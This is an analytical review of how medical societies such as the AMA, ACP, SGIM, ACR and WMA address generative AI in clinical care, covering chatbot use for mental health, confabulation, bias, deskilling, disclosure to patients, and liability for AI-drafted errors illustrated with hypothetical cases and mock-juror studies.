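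The European Psychiatric Association appears to have no guidance specific to generative AI. *Digitalising mental health care* (Kalman, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) made recommendations on its behalf about digital care in general. Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists has discussed chatbot use mainly as a consequence of long waits for treatment. Its *Half a million children on mental health waiting lists in England* (2026) counted 550,610 children and young people waiting for treatment, 53% of them for over a year, and warned that the delay could lead to a "dangerous reliance" on chatbots. The college presents this as a fear, not a measured effect.

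### Whether chatbots widen access to care

Waiting lists are also the best argument for chatbots. Jacobson told the committee that about one in three people has a mental health disorder in a given year, that most of them in the United States don't receive even minimally adequate treatment, and that the country has far too few professionals. A chatbot is cheap and available at night. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that it may be the only private outlet for some young people who live in unsafe homes or have no adult they trust.

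Many users also say that chatbots help. In the survey that Wright cited, 63.4% of those who used language models for support reported better mental health, and 9% reported a harmful response. The 63.4% figure doesn't establish a benefit, because people who felt worse may have stopped using the chatbots and some who improved would have improved anyway. The 9% figure includes only harm that users recognized, and someone whose delusion a chatbot has just confirmed probably wouldn't recognize it.

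The evidence is stronger for a chatbot that experts designed for therapy. In a randomized trial, Therabot users showed strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, according to the FDA's summary. Trainum nevertheless told the same meeting that there was no high-quality evidence that generative models can deliver mental health care. This seems too sweeping unless she meant that one trial isn't enough. The psychologists' advisory, which cites the Therabot trial, says more precisely that some purpose-built tools may help, that large, high-quality trials are lacking, and that these benefits don't carry over to general chatbots. Jacobson's team monitored every message in near real time and intervened when necessary, so the trial doesn't show what Therabot would do unsupervised.

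Trainum's main answer to the argument about access was that people spend time, money and hope on chatbots and miss better treatments. That is a loss for people who could otherwise see a therapist, but not for those who would otherwise go untreated. Neither association cites evidence on how many users are in each group, and the psychologists call for research on how chatbots affect people's decisions to seek care.

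The American Psychological Association also worries that governments and insurers will treat chatbots as a reason to spend less on human care. It calls putting unregulated chatbots ahead of that investment "an abdication of our responsibility." The FDA's committee was similarly concerned that poorer patients would get a bot while others saw a clinician. These are good reasons to keep training and paying therapists, but people on waiting lists still need guidance on what to do in the meantime.

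The association has since begun to advise such people. Its 2026 guide suggests that they ask a chatbot for strategies based on research, check its medical information with a practitioner, limit their time with it and prompt it to challenge their thinking. This is sensible advice for an adult who is worried but thinking clearly. However, someone losing touch with reality is unlikely to ask a chatbot to challenge their thinking, and people without a practitioner can't check its medical information with one.

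Better trials could settle part of the disagreement. The psychologists and the FDA's committee both want researchers to stop relying on comparisons with people on a waiting list, because almost any attention may seem helpful compared with none. They are right if the question is whether a chatbot can replace a therapist. But for a teenager in England who faces a year's wait, the alternative is the waiting list, so a trial comparing a supervised chatbot with waiting would be more relevant.

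## Choosing risks and safeguards in general medicine

Internists and family physicians may encounter several kinds of AI in one morning, including programs that write up their visits, programs that draft replies to patients' messages, and insurers' software that turns down scans they ordered. A small practice has no laboratory director or imaging physicist to test these tools. The guidance for general medicine therefore has less on testing than the radiologists' guidance, and more on how physicians should behave when they use AI.

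### What each body puts first

The three American bodies don't formally rank the risks, but their wording shows which ones worry them most. SGIM is the clearest, telling clinicians in *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations* that errors and omissions are generative AI's major technical weakness.

The AMA lists seven risks that a practice's policy on generative AI should cover: incorrect or falsified responses, gaps in the training data, lack of oversight, bias, privacy, cybersecurity and physicians' liability. The AMA also has a long set of rules on insurers' use of AI.

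In a 2024 paper, the American College of Physicians (ACP) called for clinical safety, effectiveness and health equity to be a "top priority," but the paper was about AI in general. ACP even describes it in a short summary, *Quick Look*, as being about predictive AI, which estimates, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis.

Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) explains the three guideposts that ACP built its 2026 ethics paper around. Relationality means protecting the relationship between patient and physician. (ACP's press release has "Rationality," evidently a misprint.) Self-governance means that physicians use their own judgment and look for bias instead of deferring to AI. Competence means keeping the skills that heavy use of AI could erode.

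| Risk | ACP, 2024 | SGIM, 2024 | AMA, 2024 | ACP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation and omission | Confabulation discussed mainly as a matter of wording | The major technical weakness | First of seven risks of generative AI | A reason for physicians to keep their skills |
| Bias | Equity a top priority | A major concern | Fourth of seven | One of four positions |
| Loss of skill | Physicians should be able to decide without AI | Not covered | Covered only indirectly | An ethical issue |
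| Commercial conflicts | Brief warning about hidden agendas | Covered at length | Mostly about insurers | Saved time should not mean more patients |
| Environmental cost | Last of ten recommendations | Not covered | Not covered | Energy use and location of data centers |

### What changed between ACP's two papers

The biggest change is in ACP's audience. Most of the ten recommendations of 2024 were for developers, regulators, Congress and health systems. The 2026 paper has four positions, three of which give physicians something to do. RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026) lists all four in full. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), ACP thought existing guidance dealt mostly with how organizations should govern algorithms, and too little with what a physician owes a patient.

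ACP also addressed generative tools, which it had chosen to leave mostly aside in 2024 because it considered them too new to judge. SGIM had approved a whole statement on them that spring.

In its 2026 press release, the American College of Physicians noted that there was still no consensus on privacy, disclosure or fairness. The College wants standard labels that show physicians and patients how fair a model is, but epocrates points out that nobody has yet validated the measures they would display.

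ACP's general principle is that AI should not replace physicians' decisions. It now also says that autonomous AI should be rare, limited to simple, low-risk decisions, and always able to bring in a clinician.

### Statements from Italy and the World Medical Association

The Italian Society of Internal Medicine published its position paper in December 2025. In *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, Balsano, Cabitza and colleagues (2025) make ten recommendations, and each corresponds to one of ACP's ten from 2024, though the order differs. The recommendation on inequality has the same three parts as ACP's, with the Italian government in place of Congress. The agreement is therefore poor evidence that internists in different countries reached the same view independently. The Italian paper also adds advice on chatbots and energy use, and a passage on users' duties under European law.

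The World Medical Association (WMA), which represents national medical associations, asks for a "physician-in-the-loop" in its October 2025 statement (WMA, 2025). This means that a licensed physician reviews AI output before it affects care and makes the final decision. The statement mentions generative AI only in an appendix of definitions, but its sections on skills and patients' rights are more detailed than most.

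### Confabulation and omission

Omissions in AI-written text are harder for a physician to catch than false statements, because the physician has to remember what is missing. SGIM treats omissions as a separate kind of error, whereas the AMA mentions incomplete answers only as a result of gaps in the training data.

SGIM doesn't assume that physicians will catch every mistake. It wants technologists to build in obvious ways to verify the output, perhaps by linking each sentence to its source in the record. Ideally, it says, physicians would need to question the AI no more than pilots need to question their GPS. The comparison is too generous to language models, because engineers can check a GPS position against a known location, but there is often no single correct care plan to check against.

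In ACP's 2024 paper on AI, Daneshvar and colleagues report that experts are as prone as beginners to automation bias, or relying too much on automated systems, and that training hardly changes this. They still recommend training at every level of medical education. In June 2026, AMA delegates also "highly recommended" training before anyone uses AI in the medical record, according to Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (2026). Training may help physicians choose tools and recognize typical errors, even if, as ACP reports, it does little to prevent them from trusting the output too much.

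ACP also suggests avoiding words such as "think," "learn" and "hallucinate," which may encourage people to trust software as they would a person. This advice is easy to follow, but it probably won't do much to keep a tired physician with 20 notes to sign from trusting the software too much.

The evidence for ACP's starkest warning, that using AI without understanding it can be fatal, is thin. ACP cites an analysis of 266 reports to the FDA about 25 devices. The reports included 238 malfunctions, 25 injuries and one death. The death appears in an anonymous report about insulin-dosing software that lowered patients' blood sugar too fast, and the manufacturer could not confirm it. The person who filed the report blamed the software's dosing, not a physician's poor understanding of AI.

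### Bias

ACP has the most evidence on bias. Daneshvar and colleagues cite a federal review of 17 studies that covered 18 health care algorithms. Thirteen of the algorithms might worsen racial and ethnic disparities, four might lessen them, and one probably had no effect. The review dates from December 2023, so it provides little evidence about the language models physicians use now.

SGIM points out that bias can also come from how a clinic uses a model. If patients must talk to a chatbot before they can see a person, those who can't afford to go elsewhere can't avoid it. That would be unfair even if the chatbot were equally accurate for everyone.

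In 2026 ACP advised physicians not to assume that every model is biased or to withhold AI from particular groups. According to epocrates, ACP reasoned that withholding AI can create a feedback loop in which the model gets worse for the patients left out. This advice is hard to reconcile with the American College of Radiology's suggestion that practices stop using a tool on children if its performance falls significantly. Practices could satisfy both by continuing to run the tool on those patients' data but hiding the output from physicians until the tool improves.

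### Loss of skill

Deskilling, the loss of clinical skills through reliance on AI, gained more prominence in ACP's guidance than any other risk. In 2024, ACP discussed it under medical education. It wanted physicians to remain able to make decisions without AI so that they could catch its errors and keep working if the system went down. In 2026, ACP called deskilling an ethical issue because patients are harmed when AI is wrong and the physician can no longer tell. Psychiatric Times reports particular concern about trainees, who might never acquire the skills.

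The AMA's main safeguard is to have AI output checked by a licensed physician with the training to do the same task unaided. This depends on preventing deskilling, which the AMA's 2024 report doesn't discuss. A resident who has worked out every diagnosis with a language model might get a license without being able to diagnose patients unaided.

The WMA makes the most practical suggestions. It wants health care organizations to offer refresher sessions using simulation, have physicians practice their skills periodically, and write down what to do when the AI fails. It doesn't suggest how often physicians should practice. That probably varies, since a physician who reads a heart tracing every day needs less practice than one who sees a rare emergency once a year.

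### Privacy and commercial interests

The AMA warns that physicians who type a patient's history into a chatbot often can't delete it later or stop the company from using it for training. Its report mistakenly calls ChatGPT open-source. The error matters for privacy because a hospital can run an open-source model on its own computers, while text typed into ChatGPT goes to OpenAI. The AMA recommends following privacy law, for example by signing a contract that binds the vendor to HIPAA's rules. It adds that some companies have labeled their software "HIPAA compliant" when the law did not apply to them.

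Balsano and colleagues report that many clinicians already use general chatbots on their own initiative for tasks such as finding a patient's history or filling in forms. They want this work to move to certified health care platforms. That is sensible as long as the platforms are good enough that physicians don't go back to the chatbots.

SGIM discusses AI companies' conflicts of interest more than the others do. It warns that these companies may publish only flattering evaluations, and that a model may be designed to increase a hospital's revenue instead of improving patients' health. Drug companies have similar incentives, but they must produce extensive studies before selling a drug. SGIM asks technology companies to pay for clinical trials and studies of results in practice. This would produce more evidence, but independent researchers would need to control the studies' design and publication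 because the companies would be funding them.

The AMA sees insurers as the main commercial threat. It cites a ProPublica investigation which found that Cigna denied 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each one. It also cites lawsuits against UnitedHealthcare and Humana, in which plaintiffs allege that 90% of one model's denials were faulty. The AMA describes these systems as automated decision-making tools and does not suggest that they generate text.

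Under the AMA's policy, a physician in the relevant specialty would review every denial that AI recommends, and the patient's own physician could argue the case before the decision is final. In June 2026 the AMA called for audits of insurers' AI at least once a year and after every significant change to a model. It also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind each denial. SGIM had warned in 2024 that one AI might recommend a treatment that an insurer's AI then denies.

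### Environmental cost

Daneshvar and colleagues cited an estimate that training a single language-processing model can emit about 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car. They expected newer models to emit much more and called for further study. In 2026, ACP added concerns about the energy each query uses and the placement of data centers in socially vulnerable communities.

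Balsano and colleagues, writing for the Italian society, ask physicians to use AI in moderation, and only where there is a good clinical reason, until its environmental impact falls. Physicians will find this hard to follow without knowing the impact of each use. If the model in ACP's example wrote 100 million notes, training it would account for about 3 grams of emissions per note, not counting emissions from running it. Balsano and colleagues know of no system for certifying the environmental footprint of medical AI, so a physician can't look the figure up.

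### Telling patients about AI

The AMA asks physicians and hospitals to disclose their use of AI, but not to obtain informed consent for it. Disclosure can be one sentence telling the patient that AI is influencing a decision. Informed consent also requires the physician to explain the risks, benefits and alternatives, and the patient then agrees or refuses. The AMA argues that consent can involve long forms, legal language and delays, which may discourage people. But disclosure alone gives patients no right to refuse the AI. Under the AMA's approach, they can instead ask a licensed clinician for an additional review.

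The AMA also wants documentation, and it uses the word in two ways. In its discussion, documentation means a technical record of how a system was designed and how it reaches decisions. In the policy itself, it includes a note in the patient's medical record that AI played a part. This second kind applies more broadly than disclosure, because it covers any AI that directly affects the medical record, even if the AI did not influence a decision that day.

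The AMA limited disclosure to decisions at the point of care and separated it from consent, which met the objection that its earlier draft would overburden hospitals. Its answer to critics who feared that disclosure would harm the relationship between patients and physicians is weaker. It treats the public's discomfort with AI as a reason for openness, citing a Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their clinician relied on AI. The critics could cite the same survey to argue that disclosure will upset patients.

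In a 2019 survey that Daneshvar and colleagues cite, about 96% of 926 respondents thought it important to be told when AI had played a big role in their diagnosis or treatment, and about 87% thought so even for a small role. These answers make a good case for disclosure out of respect for patients, but they don't show how disclosure affects patients' trust in their physicians, which was the critics' concern.

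In 2024 ACP recommended that patients and physicians know, "when possible," that AI was probably in use. It chose this wording because physicians often don't know when AI is in use. A physician can easily tell a patient that an insulin pump uses AI, but may not realize that the record system or a search engine does. ACP also left open whether patients needed to hear about administrative tools. Its 2026 paper, as quoted in Psychiatric Times, favored "erring on the side of disclosure" because AI is new and patients are concerned about it.

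"When possible" concerns whether a physician is able to tell the patient, while "erring on the side of disclosure" is advice for a physician who could tell the patient but isn't sure it matters. ACP previously had no advice for the unsure physician. The new advice doesn't help physicians who don't know the AI is there, and only hospitals and vendors can fix that. The AMA noted in 2024 that a new federal rule would require record-system companies to explain their predictive AI to users, but would not cover tools that physicians open on the internet or a phone.

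Physicians still have to decide how much to tell patients about AI. In his slides *Ethics and AI in Healthcare*, DeCamp (2025), who led ACP's ethics paper the following year, pointed to an approach based on how close the AI is to a decision that affects the patient. Software that recommends a cancer drug is far closer to such a decision than software that books appointments. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* separates choices that depend on a patient's own preferences from those that apply to everyone in a setting. A clinic's choice of record system would apply to everyone, so asking each patient about it would achieve little.

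The WMA would give patients more rights than the AMA would. It wants them to be able, where feasible, to refuse AI and ask for an assessment by humans only. For systems too technical to explain fully, it proposes "consent for governance," in which patients rely on physicians, institutions and regulators to protect them. This is closer to trust than to consent, especially if the patient can't refuse. The Italian society recommends telling patients about AI use "whenever feasible," but then says it wants explicit disclosure wherever AI is involved. SGIM's statement is entirely about generative AI, but makes no recommendation on telling patients that a physician used it.

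### An AI note-taker

Suppose a man with an irregular heartbeat tells his internist that he stopped taking his blood thinner a week ago because of nosebleeds. An AI note-taker, often called an ambient scribe, records the conversation and drafts a note that lists the blood thinner as a current medicine and omits the nosebleeds. If the internist signs it, the next physician may not realize that the man has lost his protection against a stroke.

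The AMA would expect the practice to have a policy on generative AI before it turned the program on. The internist must review the draft before it becomes part of the record, and the record should show that AI helped write the note. It is less clear whether the AMA would want the internist to tell the patient that AI was used, because the program doesn't recommend treatment but its note could easily influence the next decision. If the program also writes a summary for the patient, the AMA wants the summary to carry a notice that AI produced it.

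ACP's 2026 advice is simpler. According to epocrates, it says the internist should tell the man that an AI scribe is running and how the practice handles the data. Laws in some American states also require everyone's agreement before anyone records a conversation. The WMA would let the man refuse the scribe where feasible, and here the internist can easily switch it off and type. The WMA also wants physicians to know what such systems collect about the physicians themselves, since an employer could use recordings and keystrokes to monitor their work.

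All of this depends on the internist spotting the mistake. Suppose that 1 note in 50 contains an important error and the internist signs 100 notes a week. Two of those notes will contain an important error, and an internist who catches 90% of such notes will still sign one about every five weeks. Checking each note straight after the visit should help, especially with omissions, because the internist still remembers the conversation.

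ACP wants any time that AI saves to go to better visits rather than extra appointments. SGIM asks for a balance between seeing more patients and improving the experience of care. ACP's approach would also make the notes safer, because a fuller schedule leaves less time for checking them. But AI may not save much time. In the pilot of AI-drafted messages that SGIM cited, measures of burden and burnout improved although physicians spent no less time on the work.

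### An AI-suggested diagnosis

Suppose a woman has had months of tiredness, weight loss and dizziness, and her physician suspects depression. The physician describes the case to a chatbot without naming her. The chatbot suggests Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of certain hormones.

SGIM tells clinicians not to use generative AI for a decision unless they are confident they can justify the decision to patients and peers. This physician can, because the symptoms fit, the disease is dangerous if untreated, and the first test is a simple blood sample. SGIM also hopes models can explain their suggestions step by step. The explanation might help the physician check the argument, but the model generates it the same way as the suggestion, so it may also contain confabulations.

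The AMA wants physicians to apply their own judgment earlier in the process when the potential for harm is greater. Here, the physician could list possible diagnoses before opening the chatbot. The list would make it easier to notice when the chatbot has changed the physician's mind, and writing it would keep the physician practicing diagnosis.

Telling the patient is easy in this case, because the physician typed the question and knows AI was involved. The physician can say in one sentence that a computer program raised a condition worth testing for. In 2026 ACP also asked physicians to prepare to describe the AI's function and to say whether it suits the patient, much as they already do with trial results. Physicians can do this for a tool tested on a known group of patients. A general chatbot usually comes with no description of such a group, so the physician may have to admit to not knowing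 how well it works for patients like this one.

The physician would find it harder to know what to disclose if the chatbot had simply agreed that the woman was depressed. The AMA's definition of disclosure covers AI that directly affects a decision, but a physician reassured by the chatbot might stop looking for other causes without noticing its influence. ACP's newer advice would favor telling the patient anyway. A note in her record would also help, because a colleague who saw her still tired three months later would know that the second opinion had come from a chatbot.

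## Deciding who answers for an error

A physician who signs an AI-written note or acts on a chatbot's suggestion may have to answer for it, and so may the hospital and the software company. Professional responsibility is what a physician owes patients and colleagues, and a medical board or employer can act on a breach even if nobody was hurt. Legal liability is an obligation to compensate an injured patient, who generally has to prove that the physician owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. The maker of a product is accountable for its performance and may have to report failures, fix them or withdraw the product, whether or not anyone sues.

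The societies often don't distinguish between these ideas. They cannot assign legal liability, which is up to courts and lawmakers. When a society writes about liability, it is either predicting what courts will do or asking lawmakers to change the rules.

### Where the societies place responsibility

The American College of Radiology (ACR) assigns responsibility most bluntly. In the Council version of its practice parameter, it says that practices and their qualified end-users ultimately bear responsibility and liability for care that involves AI, and it attaches no liability to manufacturers. A qualified end-user is a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI, has trained on the tool and can judge whether its output is valid.

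The American College of Radiology changed both passages during drafting. What appears to be an earlier draft defined the qualified end-user as a licensed "practitioner" who could interpret images unaided. "Practitioner" can include people who are not physicians. That draft also made practices and physicians liable for care that physicians gave under the practice's oversight. The later wording covers any care in which AI is used, so it can apply to a report that no physician read.

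Under the AMA's 2019 policy, liability should be assigned so that whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm has a reason to do so. Its 2024 policy applies this principle to several situations. Developers of autonomous systems that screen, diagnose or treat must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, insure themselves and put this in their agreements with users. An organization that requires physicians to use an AI system takes on all applicable liability if the requirement prevents them from reducing the risk. Anyone who imposes or enforces a contractual gag clause, which forbids customers to disclose flaws or harm to patients, assumes liability for any harm. Physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety.

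The AMA is less reassuring to physicians in the discussion that precedes the policy. It holds them ultimately responsible for choosing and using tools appropriately, and warns that claiming not to know how a system works will probably weaken their defense. They could also face claims for using a tool on patients it was not intended for, or for choosing one with no evidence of clinical validation. The policy sets out the law the AMA wants, while the discussion predicts how courts will apply existing law, so the two conflict less than they seem to. But a physician who reads only the policy may underestimate the legal risk the AMA describes.

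The exemption for physicians who had no reason to worry is also narrow for generative AI. The AMA's own report warns that these tools fabricate content, so a physician who has read it would find it hard to claim ignorance.

In the policy's section on misinformation, the AMA repeats that developers must accept liability for system failure or misdiagnosis and insure against it, but omits the word "autonomous." Read literally, this covers the maker of any tool that generates content, including one that drafts reports for a physician to check. The omission may be a slip, because the AMA refers back to its 2019 policy, which applies the same demand only to autonomous systems.

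The American College of Physicians (ACP) recommended in 2024 that developers be accountable for how their models perform. Daneshvar and colleagues describe this mainly as a matter for regulators. They want government and independent bodies to oversee AI, and users to report adverse events to agencies such as the FDA. They also want clinicians to have an easy way to point out errors, and developers to have a way to correct them. They don't say whether a developer should compensate an injured patient, so their recommendation could help get a faulty model fixed but would do little to support the patient's legal claim.

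In February 2026, the College of American Pathologists (CAP) told Congress, "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses," according to CAP Today's *Pathology and AI* (2026). CAP was clearly claiming professional responsibility, but the article mentions no position on liability. CAP also argued that local pathologists are the "best-positioned experts" to evaluate AI on their own laboratories' data. Under the AMA's principle, liability goes to whoever is best positioned to know the risks, so a vendor could quote CAP to argue that the pathologist should be liable. The 2025 article by pathologists on the ethics of generative AI would help a vendor less, because it called for vendors, regulators and professionals to share accountability.

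Psychiatry's guidance has concentrated on companies and regulators. The American Psychiatric Association's requests to the FDA, for example, concern the product, not who pays for an injury. Individual psychiatrists do worry about being sued. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Stroud, Curtis and colleagues interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family physicians about hypothetical tools, including a therapy chatbot and a program that flags patients at risk of suicide. The physicians raised legal liability as one of the risks. All 42 worked for one health system in the Upper Midwest, and the interviews took place in early 2022, before ChatGPT, so they don't establish how common the worry is now.

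The other societies' liability clauses are also little help with the chatbots that patients use on their own, since no physician is involved.

### The "AI supervisor" argument

The Society of General Internal Medicine (SGIM) disputes an assumption behind the radiologists' rule, that physicians will "supervise" generative AI by checking its output for mistakes. *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations* describes this as a growing expectation and calls it "a bold supposition." Physicians may not notice when a tool performs badly, and they may not want to give up their present work to become an "AI supervisor." SGIM wants technologists to build AI that physicians can trust and that assists clinicians instead of relying on clinicians to assist it.

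The ACR's qualified end-user is very similar to the supervisor that SGIM rejects. This end-user is a physician who trains to judge the tool's output and is liable for misjudging it. The AMA also requires a physician to do a final review before AI creates a record on that physician's behalf.

But SGIM tells health care organizations to leave final decisions to physicians, whatever the AI recommends. It also says clinicians must be able to justify any decision they make with generative AI. Together, these rules could put clinicians back in the role of supervisor without calling them that.

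The two positions are compatible if deciding and checking are separate jobs. An internist who receives a potassium result from a laboratory has full authority over the treatment but doesn't repeat the test. The laboratory answers for the accuracy of the result. SGIM seems to want a similar arrangement for AI.

The arrangement works for potassium tests because the laboratory has checked that the test is reliable and will answer for a wrong result. Generative AI mostly lacks both safeguards. SGIM considers errors and omissions the technology's major weakness, but it does not recommend making developers liable for them. A physician who has to justify a decision must therefore check the facts behind it, which means supervising the AI. SGIM nearly concedes this when it asks technologists to provide obvious ways to verify output, since a physician will usually do the verifying.

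SGIM's position is therefore consistent as a goal for future tools but not as advice about unreliable ones. It would be stronger if SGIM had said who should answer for wrong output in the meantime. For example, a developer could guarantee that its software copies medication doses correctly from the record and accept liability for any mistakes in that task. Physicians would then have a good reason to stop checking the doses.

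The argument is also a problem for ACR. Liability gives radiologists a reason to check more carefully, but if they often miss AI errors even when they try to catch them, which experiments can test, liability will protect patients less than ACR's rule suggests.

### A nodule that is not there

Suppose a man with a persistent cough has a CT scan of his chest. A generative model drafts the report and describes a 12-millimeter nodule in the right lung, where there is only a blood vessel. The radiologist, who is behind schedule, glances at the images and signs the report. The man's internist refers him for a biopsy, which finds normal tissue, but the needle collapses his lung and he spends three days in the hospital.

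The table shows how each society's document applies to this case and to two variations. In one, the hospital required radiologists to use the tool. In the other, the draft went into the medical record without a physician's review. The pathologists' statement is about laboratories, so their entry is by analogy.

| Document | Radiologist signed | Hospital required the tool | Nobody reviewed the draft |
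|---|---|---|---|
| ACR parameter | Radiologist and practice liable | No change | Practice liable, but no obvious end-user |
| AMA policy | Radiologist, perhaps with the vendor | Hospital, if its rule prevented careful reading | Vendor, if the tool was sold as autonomous; otherwise probably the hospital |
| ACP paper, 2024 | Vendor accountable for the model's performance | No change | No change, but AI has replaced a physician's decision |
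| SGIM statement | Radiologist cannot justify the finding; vendor relied too much on checking | Hospital should have consulted physicians first | Hospital failed to leave the decision to a physician |
| CAP statement, 2026 | The diagnosis is the physician's | No change | No physician made a diagnosis |

In the original case, none of the societies would excuse the radiologist, who signed a finding that the images don't support. The physician who did the biopsy may also have to answer for the error, because that physician presumably looked at a scan to aim the needle. The internist has a better defense, because internists normally rely on a radiologist's signed report, and this internist may not have known that AI drafted it.

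The societies differ mostly over the vendor's liability. ACR firmly states that practices and end-users bear the liability, and it leaves out the vendor. That is hard to reconcile with its warning that malpractice liability is unclear for foundation models that produce a whole reading. ACR also doesn't say how a practice and a radiologist should divide the cost. The man's lawyer would probably sue both, and they would have to settle their shares between themselves.

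The AMA's principle applies to both the radiologist and the vendor. The radiologist had the images and was best placed to catch this mistake, while the vendor was best placed to know how often its model's drafts include nodules that don't exist. The rule for autonomous systems doesn't apply, because a physician was supposed to check the draft. The vendor is liable only under the later clause that omits "autonomous," or under the rule on gag clauses if it had stopped other hospitals from disclosing similar mistakes.

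If the hospital required the tool, the outcome under the AMA's policy depends on whether the requirement stopped the radiologist from reducing the risk. A radiologist who had to start from the draft but could still take ten minutes over the scan would get little protection, while one whose hospital expected a signed report every two minutes would have a much stronger case. The AMA doesn't say how much pressure is enough, and the parties to a dispute would probably argue mainly about that. Radiologists under such pressure would be wise to object in writing before anything goes wrong.

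ACR makes no exception for tools that an employer requires, so an employed radiologist who had no say in buying a tool is as liable as a partner who chose it. SGIM and ACP have no liability rule for this situation, but SGIM does ask health care organizations to work with physicians to understand whether new AI workflows and responsibilities are acceptable. A hospital that imposed the tool without consulting its physicians would have ignored that request.

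The change in ACR's wording matters in the case without review. Under the earlier draft, the practice could have argued that no physician had provided the care, but the later wording rules out that argument. ACR also advises against communicating or permanently storing AI output that a qualified end-user has not incorporated into the usual report, so the practice would have gone against two parts of the same document.

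For the AMA, a vendor's liability depends largely on how it sold the tool. If it sold the software as an autonomous reader of scans, it must accept liability for the misdiagnosis. If it sold the software only for drafting and the hospital skipped the review, the hospital used it outside its intended purpose and the vendor has a good defense. This gives vendors a reason to label their products as assistants even if they expect customers to rely on them heavily. Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues (2026), in *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, doubt that such a label should be enough. They argue that a vendor may not meet its duty to warn merely by stating in its terms of use that the physician makes the final judgment. It may also need to provide specific accuracy figures and a procedure for cases in which the physician and the AI disagree.

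### Society documents in court

The man's lawyer would want to show that the hospital fell below the standard of care, which is the care a court expects of a reasonable physician in the same circumstances. If the hospital had never tested the tool on its own scans or trained its radiologists, an expert witness could point out that ACR recommends both in its parameter. A hospital that had followed all the recommendations could cite the parameter in its defense.

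In a disclaimer in the preamble, ACR cautions against using the parameter in litigation. It also suggests that a physician who departs substantially from the parameter may want to record why.

ACR cites two court cases in a footnote. In *Iowa Medical Society v. Iowa Board of Nursing* (2013), the Iowa Supreme Court refused to treat an ACR technical standard as a national rule on who may perform fluoroscopy, which is live X-ray imaging. ACR says the court relied on the standard's stated purpose as an educational tool. In *Stanley v. McCarver* (2003), an Arizona appeals case, a concurring judge called published standards of specialty organizations "useful in determining the duty owed or the standard of care."

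The Iowa case supports the disclaimer, but it was about who may perform a procedure, not whether a physician had injured a patient. The Arizona opinion is closer to the nodule case and favors using society documents, but it is a concurring opinion and doesn't bind other courts. Together they suggest that a court probably won't treat the parameter as law but may well let an expert refer to it. ACR's disclaimer affects how much weight the document gets but is unlikely to keep it out of court.

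The AMA expects specialties to have more influence than ACR's disclaimer implies. Its policy is that specialty societies should set the standards for AI use in their own fields, and it predicts in its report that AI will become part of specialty-specific standards of care. It would be odd for a court to ignore the documents in which societies set those standards.

ACR's sentence on liability could also hurt its members, because a vendor's lawyer could read it to the jury as the radiologists' own view that practices and physicians, and by implication not vendors, are liable. The AMA's clauses would be less useful to either side, because they mostly describe what the law should be.

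### Biased algorithms

ACP and the AMA disagree most clearly about discrimination. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in covered health programs, and the federal health department issued a rule applying it to clinical algorithms. According to the AMA's 2024 description, the final rule requires physicians and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify discrimination by an algorithm and reduce the harm. The AMA supported the ban on discrimination but strongly opposed new liability for physicians. Daneshvar and colleagues, writing for ACP, supported proposals to enforce the law against discriminatory uses of algorithms.

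The AMA's objection follows from its general principle, since a physician can rarely inspect the data behind a model. But the rule requires reasonable efforts, not perfect knowledge, and the AMA's own policy would leave physicians open to liability if they had reason to know of a problem. The two differ mostly on who has to look for problems. If a clinic uses a score that gives Black patients too low a priority for follow-up care, the rule requires the clinic to make some effort to find this out, while the AMA would protect a physician who had heard of no concerns and so never asked.

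### What mock jurors decide

Few AI malpractice cases have produced public verdicts, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, published in *NEJM AI*. Participants read about two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality that led to delayed treatment and the patient's death. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five conditions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates.

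For the brain bleed, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case involved no AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist had not. When both had missed it, support for the patient fell from half to a third if participants were told the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its "no bleed" results that are wrong.

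These results complicate ACR's advice to log each time a radiologist overrules the AI. The log helps a practice learn, but when the AI was right, it also gives a patient's lawyer a dated record of the radiologist overruling it. However, a practice that has tested the tool locally can show the jury the tool's error rates, which appear to help the defense.

Some of the same researchers then tested whether the order of work matters. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. The radiologist read the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of duty in the single-reading version, compared with 53% in the two-reading version. If the groups were the same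 size, the difference of about 22 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

A department could adopt the two-reading method for ordinary detectors fairly easily. But if software drafts the reports, radiologists would have to form their own opinion before opening the draft, which would use up much of the time the software saves.

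Both experiments tested only missed findings, not false ones like the man's nodule, so the results don't show how a jury would treat his radiologist. They do help explain how such a mistake might happen. A radiologist who wrongly deletes a nodule from the draft can expect little sympathy, so keeping a doubtful one may seem safer. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that this pressure not to disagree with AI leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients and higher costs for everyone.

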